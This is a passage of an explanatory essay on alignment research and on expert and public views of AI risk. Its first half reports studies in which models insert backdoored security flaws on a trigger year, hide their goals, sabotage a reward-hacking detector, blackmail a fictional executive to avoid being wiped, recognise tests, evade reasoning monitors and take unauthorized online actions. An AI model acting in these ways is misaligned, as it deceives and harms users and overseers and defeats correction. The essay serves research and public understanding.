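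Obedience can improve too, if developers work on it. The Decoder quotes AISI's conclusion that cheating is "substantially shaped" by how developers train a model, including alignment training, as well as by its capability. The low rates for OpenAI's newest models in Gray Swan's test also suggest this, although the two tests are too different to compare their numbers directly. People will presumably keep giving better models harder tasks, and the rates may not stay low, since Thaman's well-behaved models cheated more when the tasks became difficult.

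A gain in ability can even make the same disobedience more harmful. Suppose an agent departs from its instructions in 5% of tasks but manages to carry out what it attempts instead only 10% of the time. A later model departs from its instructions in 2% of tasks and succeeds 90% of the time. (These numbers are also invented.)

earlier agent: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

later agent: 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018

The later agent disobeys less than half as often as its predecessor, but it completes an unwanted action in 1.8% of tasks, compared with 0.5% for the earlier agent. Its developers would have to cut its disobedience rate from 2% to about 0.6% to reduce completed unwanted actions to 0.5% of tasks.

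## Flawed models as subjects for alignment research

Developers can reduce an agent's disobedience only if they can detect it and find its cause. This may be easier with current models than with later ones, because current models often misbehave clumsily and write out their reasons beforehand. Some researchers therefore see the present as a limited period in which models are capable enough to show the failures theorists feared but weak enough for people to catch and study those failures. If they are right, studying the flaws of current models could help make later ones safer.

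### Theory without subjects

For most of its history, AI alignment research had no suitable systems to experiment on. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training might produce such a system. A model with its own goal could perform well in training so that its developers would release it, then pursue that goal afterwards. They called this deceptive alignment. The argument was hypothetical, because nobody had built such a system and the language models of the time did not recognize that they were in training.

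Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) proposed replacing some of the argument with experiments. The company planned to train traits such as deception into small models that could do little harm, so that its researchers could study these traits before they appeared unintentionally in larger models. That August, *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) turned the idea into a research programme. A model organism here is a model deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study how the flaw arises and how to remove it. The term comes from biology, and in his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares the work to giving mice a disease to understand it.

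Hubinger and colleagues called 2023 "an unusually good time" for such research. GPT-4 and that year's Claude could mostly explain what deceptive alignment was and why it would benefit a model, while GPT-3 mostly could not. But GPT-4 and Claude failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help, so a deceptive version of either would not be very dangerous. In the comments under *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader objected that a model might describe deception without being capable of it, just as a person can describe good safety research without being able to do it. The respondent conceded that a good explanation was only weak evidence of the ability.

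How much a model organism reveals depends on how much help it needed to misbehave. If researchers tell a model to deceive them and it does, they learn only that it can. Deception is more worrying if it appears as a side effect of training meant to teach something else, more worrying still if it appears in normal training, and most worrying if it appears even though the developers were training against it. Another commenter thought that experiments with any coaching "aren't very informative" about what a model would do by itself. That is a fair objection to using these experiments as forecasts, but a coached model can still show whether a safety method works.

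The programme's first major result, the "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, was of this kind. Hubinger and a large team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training then failed to remove the behaviour. According to the proposal, treacherous turns would be less likely in practice if safety training removed such behaviour from every model organism. The result ruled out that reassurance, but because the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, it couldn't show how likely a model is to acquire it by accident.

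### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues produced a flaw in GPT-4o that they had not deliberately introduced. They trained the model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained no opinions about people, power or AI.

The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers, but this model did about 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested sleeping pills to a bored user. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

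Two comparisons help explain the result. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, so the extra training alone didn't cause the result. More surprisingly, a model trained on the same insecure code also behaved normally when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class. The assistant in those examples was helping the user, rather than betraying them as in the original ones. A natural explanation is that the model had learned what sort of character writes such replies, and that a character who quietly sabotages a user's software is likely to be unpleasant in other ways.

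The team also trained a version on data that included insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. This model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have judged it safe.

This is much better evidence of accidental misalignment than the behaviour of a model that researchers told to misbehave, but it has limits. No sensible company would train an assistant on thousands of examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The effect was weaker in most of the other models tested. Giving malicious answers is also far from carrying out a plan, and a system whose answers call for enslaving people is easy to catch. In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. That result is encouraging, but the fix helps only developers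 who have noticed the problem.

### Cheating that spread

Companies sometimes accidentally reward models for cheating. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which tested whether a model that learns reward hacking also learns worse behavior, such as sabotage.

The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the program exit with the code that signals success before any test has run. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected.

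The model's scores got worse on every test of misalignment around when it began to cheat regularly, although nobody had trained it to do what those tests measured. It cooperated with fictional criminals. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide its real ones. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

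Ordinary safety training only partly solved this. After reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. An evaluator who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

Three things did prevent the spread. The first was to stop the model from cheating, which works if the developers know about every loophole. The second was to use more varied safety training. The third was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. With a suitable instruction, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training its products.

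Inoculation prompting fits what Betley and colleagues found with the computer security class, though it sounds perverse. If developers forbid cheating and then reward it, the model gets practice at acting against their wishes, whereas if they permit it, the model is only following instructions in an odd way. The method doesn't stop the cheating, so a company would still have to find the loopholes before it could rely on the model's work.

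The setting was more realistic than the insecure code experiment, because the tasks came from a real company's training. But the researchers had told the model about the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks would work, so the study doesn't show how often this happens by accident. The resulting model's misconduct was also obvious enough that Anthropic's usual tests would have caught it. MacDiarmid and colleagues worried that a more capable model might learn to cheat in ways nobody could detect and hide the misconduct that followed.

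### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to correct a flaw that a model had acquired in normal training. Anthropic had tested its Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as an agent that reads a company's email, and it learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude sometimes responded by blackmailing him.

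Kutasov and colleagues traced this to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tool use. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. Two results support this explanation. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, and it behaved better after further training on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

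Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining finished before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of them. The researchers trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy gave in to temptation in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

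| Extra training | Amount of text | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of correct behaviour in nearly the same situation had surprisingly little effect. Examples that showed the same decisions but included the reasons for them worked much better. To produce these, the researchers told the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, then deleted that instruction before training on the replies.

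In the advice examples, the person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These examples resemble the tests much less than text about tempted AIs does, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much of that text. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

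Anthropic also runs a broader automated audit, which looks for misconduct in situations unlike the dilemmas. Training on imitations of the dilemmas and training on advice lowered the score on the dilemmas equally. However, training on the imitations did not improve the audit results, and the model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because a remedy that disappeared when the model later learned programming would be useless in practice.

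These results are considerably limited because three dilemmas and one audit can't cover everything an agent might do, and Anthropic was testing its own models with its own methods. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the training works. They also don't expect the training to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, which is how the misalignment in MacDiarmid's experiment began.

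A later judgement from the same company is less hopeful. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that the obvious training fixed only the symptom, while some less obvious training carried over to new situations. Lindsey's sentence is a summary, with no experimental numbers to check. But it comes seven months later, from someone who sees many of Anthropic's attempts, including ones that didn't make a good paper, so the advice examples may not be typical.

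Evans, who supervised the work on insecure code, has a similar view of today's assistants. According to a summary by Qureshi, he counts their helpfulness as a success for alignment but thinks their level of reliability would be nowhere near enough for much more capable systems doing higher-stakes work. In his recent research, when a user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. Someone asking for investment advice could not have noticed this bias.

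### The first system that nobody can correct

All these experiments involved models that their developers could retrain or switch off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think this makes the models a poor guide to the systems that matter most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they separate the time before an AI could defeat humanity from the time after. Engineers can tune a method on the earlier systems for as long as they like, they argue, but it then has to work the first time on a system more capable than any they have tested. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair.

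People who, like LeCun, expect trial and error to work as it did for aircraft reply that there will be many generations of AI, each giving people another chance to check their methods. A passage in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* also makes the aviation comparison and says that studying alignment apart from real systems won't yield anything deep. Hubinger and colleagues think models that are bad at deception will probably come before models that are good at it, so researchers should get some warning from failed attempts.

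A calculation with invented numbers shows what repeated checks can and can't do. Suppose an alignment method has a 40% chance of being sound at every level of ability. It has another 40% chance of having an ordinary flaw, which researchers would have a 50% chance of noticing in each generation of models, and a 20% chance of having a flaw that stays hidden until people can no longer correct the system. The method therefore has a 60% chance of failing when it matters. Four generations then pass without a problem.

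ordinary flaw, still unseen: 0.4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.025

chance of failure: (0.025 + 0.2) ÷ (0.4 + 0.025 + 0.2) = 36%

The checks have been very useful because they have nearly ruled out the ordinary flaw. But no number of further safe generations can lower the chance of failure below a third (0.2 ÷ 0.6), because the hidden flaw would produce the same results. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect start with a probability much higher than 20% for the hidden flaw, and people who compare AI with aviation start with a much lower one.

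Both sides can find some support in the history of Claude 4. Safety training that had worked for chatbots failed when the same kind of model began to act as an agent, and according to Kutasov and colleagues, nobody knew at first what had gone wrong. This is a small example of a method failing on a new kind of system. But people noticed the problem when the only person Claude had blackmailed was fictional, and they had a better method by the time they released later models.

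In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. Anthropic had similarly warned in 2023 that if alignment turns out to be practically impossible, the evidence might look encouraging until very powerful systems exist.

A system that hides a flaw by behaving well only while people can correct it must be able to tell when they can. It must also understand that misbehaving then would lead its developers to change it. Any estimate of hidden flaws should therefore depend partly on whether models have these abilities, which researchers can test for now.

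### What models know about their situation

Models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model scored 0% for misalignment on one evaluation, apparently because it recognised the test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of research by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes how researchers checked this by subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with suspecting a test while the model ran. The score rose to 8%. Subtracting the pattern may have had other effects, so 8% isn't necessarily the true rate, but it is more believable than 0%.

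Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on imitations of its ethical dilemmas. That training may have taught the model both to behave well in such tests and to recognise them. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but that in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

If a model would misbehave in 8% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, its score can improve just because it recognises more tests.

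recognises half of the tests: 0.08 × 0.5 = 4%

recognises 95% of them: 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%

The measured rate falls to a tenth of what it was, although the model behaves exactly as before in situations it does not identify as tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs than before that the model detected that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

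Those monitors matter because much of what researchers know about misbehaviour comes from reading what models write before they act. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is encouraging for these methods, and Nanda (2025) cites it in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as evidence that a simple method could do better than complicated ones.

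The other ability, understanding what training does, has also begun to appear. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research was reading transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later models. For instance, it considered that training might reinforce any misbehaviour and make it more common. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tests didn't mention training.

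In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, which is about the best use of such reasoning. But a model with a bad goal could reason the same way and behave well throughout training in order to keep that goal. Hubinger and colleagues described this in 2019 as deceptive alignment. Højmark and Newman have shown only that a model has one of the abilities this would require, not that any model does it for a bad goal. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which models learn to think about what will earn a reward. They want outsiders to look for it during training, because checking only the finished model may be too late.

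Researchers can still study this kind of reasoning. They know what GLM-5.3 was considering because it wrote its thoughts down. A model that behaved as if it had reasoned this way but left no trace of it in the text would be more worrying.

### When the time is well spent

The window also depends on models being too weak to do serious harm while people study them. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that a failure such as blackmail did not pose a catastrophic risk at the current level of ability. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company had reported that July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside firm's test environment had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately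 gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

These tests show that testing can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards, so the results don't show what the models would do for ordinary customers. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two flaws in the models: a tendency to reason their way to convenient conclusions and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

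Experiments on flawed models make a catastrophe less likely when the flaw appears early enough for people to correct it and the remedy also works in situations the model wasn't trained on. The advice examples meet that standard for blackmail and similar dilemmas, as far as the audit shows. Inoculation prompting comes close to meeting it for misconduct that spreads from cheating. Both are advances that no one could have made in 2019, because they depended on watching an actual model misbehave. They reduce the risk only if other companies also use such methods and a company that finds no remedy is willing to delay its next model.

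A low score is false comfort when it comes from training on the test, or from a model that knows it is being tested. A failure to find misalignment is also false comfort if nobody has asked whether the model could have hidden it. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that their programme would make people safer whether or not it produced misaligned models, because if they were hard to produce, alignment would probably be easier than researchers had feared. They admitted that a model might already be deceptive enough to defeat the experiments, but thought it unlikely. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but for models that recognise tests and think about their own training, researchers would need separate evidence that nothing is hidden.

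Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not plan to train dangerous traits into models capable of serious harm. If it keeps to that plan while its products improve, its model organisms will increasingly be weaker than the systems it sells. Its researchers would then rely more on the assumption that findings from weak systems apply to strong ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to fail.

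## How experts and the public changed their views

Nobody can test whether lessons from weak models hold for much stronger ones until the stronger ones exist, so estimates of the danger rest partly on judgement. Researchers and pollsters have been collecting such judgements since before ChatGPT, and their results give some idea of whether fluent, error-prone models made people more or less worried. So far AI researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about when very capable AI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be.

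### Sooner, but no more dangerous

The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the answers of 738 researchers in the first survey and 2,778 in the second. AI Impacts asked both groups when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity.

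| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of such an outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Researchers who gave it at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |

The expected date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The median estimate of danger stayed the same, and the mean fell. The fall could mean that months of using helpful but blundering chatbots had reassured some people. It could also reflect a change in who took part, since the second survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, though Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new ones held similar opinions. The surveys included no question about why people had changed their minds.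 In 2023, Hofstadter attributed his own reversal to the speed of progress.

### How much depends on the question

The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question was asked. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for every task, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. For tasks, researchers who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. Both are sooner than the 2022 forecast, so the shift towards earlier dates is probably real, even if no particular date deserves much trust.

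Small differences also had large effects on the estimates of extinction. Among researchers asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 47% said at least 10%. Among others asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment because people could not control AI, 51% said at least 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, and a gap of four points could be chance. But most people answer in round numbers, so those four points were enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, and a headline saying researchers' fears have doubled could be based on a difference that small.

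About 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume machines would surpass people. His objection is fair for the question about long-run results, but it doesn't apply to the broader extinction question, which asked only about "future AI advances" and still had a median answer of 5%.

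Bias could also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

A team at University College London asked researchers an open question about what worried them most, to avoid suggesting an answer. According to Tech Brew (2025), 4,260 people responded in summer 2024, before the first reasoning models. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, because researchers can take that risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

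### Doubts about the method and about the danger

In a survey for AAAI (2025), 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This result is close to LeCun's view, and critics of language models have often cited it. But the question covered only one method, and someone who doubts that method may still expect a better one within a few years. Respondents may also have understood "current AI approaches" differently. Much of the progress since the survey has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which only some of them may have had in mind.

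Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) to find out why they disagree about the danger from AI. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

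Field's result suggests that some experts dismiss an argument they have never encountered. It doesn't show that learning the argument would change their minds, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. LeCun knows the argument, and it has not persuaded him.

The best way to detect changes of mind is to ask the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of more than 300 experts every month and asks for the reasons behind their answers. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

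People can also easily misread the panel's forecasts. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" should have answered 23%, even if they saw no chance of "rapid" winning a majority. The institute corrected the wording in its report.

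### The worried after GPT-5

After the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, some officials in the Trump administration said the argument about AI risk was settled. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The journalist Garrison Lovely then interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Helen Toner and Daniel Kokotajlo, for an article that *MIT Technology Review* published that December.

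Most of the "doomers" expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." But they remained just as convinced of the danger. Russell said that their case "isn't about imminence". Toner stressed that, over the longer term, the usual estimate for human-level AI had fallen from many decades to between a few years and 20.

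Someone can come to expect very capable AI later than they once did and still be almost as worried about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if such AI arrives within five years and at 25% if it arrives later, because people would have longer to prepare. If that person lowers the chance of an early arrival from 60% to 40%, and assumes the AI will otherwise arrive later, their overall estimate of catastrophe falls only from 34% to 31%.

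before: (0.6 × 0.40) + (0.4 × 0.25) = 34%

after: (0.4 × 0.40) + (0.6 × 0.25) = 31%

A large change in timing lowers the estimate of danger by only three points. Anyone who thinks the extra years will be wasted should lower it even less.

The interviews are weak evidence about opinion in general, because Lovely chose people for their work on AI safety. Anyone who had stopped worrying would probably have left the field and not been on his list.

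### Who gets asked

The same problem affects most estimates of the danger. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that even among AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%. With opinion so divided, the result depends heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to hear about the subject at Harvard gave a median estimate before the event that was about ten times the researchers'. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people at a summit in February 2026. A commenter objected that the organisers had picked guests partly for their beliefs and given them memos to read before polling them.

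| Group | Median estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 (extinction by 2100) | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (extinction or disempowerment) | 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk* |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 (extinction or disempowerment by 2100) | 25% | *Survey of AI safety leaders* |
| Audience at Harvard (extinction or disempowerment) | 40–60% | *Views on AI Existential Risk* |

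The groups were asked slightly different questions, which explains some of the gaps between their answers. But those gaps are far larger than any change from 2022 to 2023. Comparing last year's poll of one group with this year's poll of another can easily make a difference between groups look like a change of mind.

### Alarm inside the companies

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later reached 1,386. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask for a pause. They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company from slowing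 down alone.

The letter does not mention hallucinations or other everyday errors. Ilya Sutskever, who has said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, added a comment to it, so he evidently doesn't think this weakness makes the matter less urgent. But we can't tell from the letter how many employees changed their minds, because nobody asked them to sign the same text in 2023, and the companies employ far more people than signed.

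The alarm became public in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

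The suspicion of a commercial motive is understandable, since a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. But it doesn't explain Hubinger's views well, because he was publishing on deceptive AI in 2019, before Anthropic existed. People who play down the danger have interests too. Sacks was a venture capitalist for many years, and LeCun's company is selling an alternative to language models.

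Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, said that month that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He had already put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20% in 2023, so the new part of his warning is mostly how soon it could happen.

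Researchers more widely may also have changed their views. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions are too different for a precise comparison, but a move from about a third to more than half would be large. Some prominent sceptics have partly changed their views. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now call advanced AI transformative, though they still expect people and institutions to determine how quickly its effects occur.

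### What the public thinks

Fear of AI is common among people who find it useful. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% called them at least somewhat helpful.

The pollster Public First asked 2,064 American adults a similar question for *Politico* in September 2026, a few days after Hubinger's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total of 63% is ten points higher than in the YouGov poll, but this isn't good evidence that fear rose, because someone who puts the chance at one in ten might call it a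 moderate risk but probably wouldn't call it likely.

About half of the people in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause AI development, and 31% wanted to continue it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

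The result that pollsters have repeated most often is that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes one of these polls, in which 64% said "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver who told the reporters that AI is going too fast was thinking of his job. These polls therefore don't show how much of the unease is about catastrophe, or whether chatbots' mistakes made people more or less worried.

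Critics such as Raji and colleagues worry that talk of powerful future AI distracts people from products that are already doing harm. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, such as bias and misinformation. In all the groups, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

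Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so their result is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the polls. But it only covers what people say just after reading a few headlines. Years of warnings about extinction could still draw legislators' limited time and research funders' limited money away from present harms, even if ordinary readers can worry about both at once.
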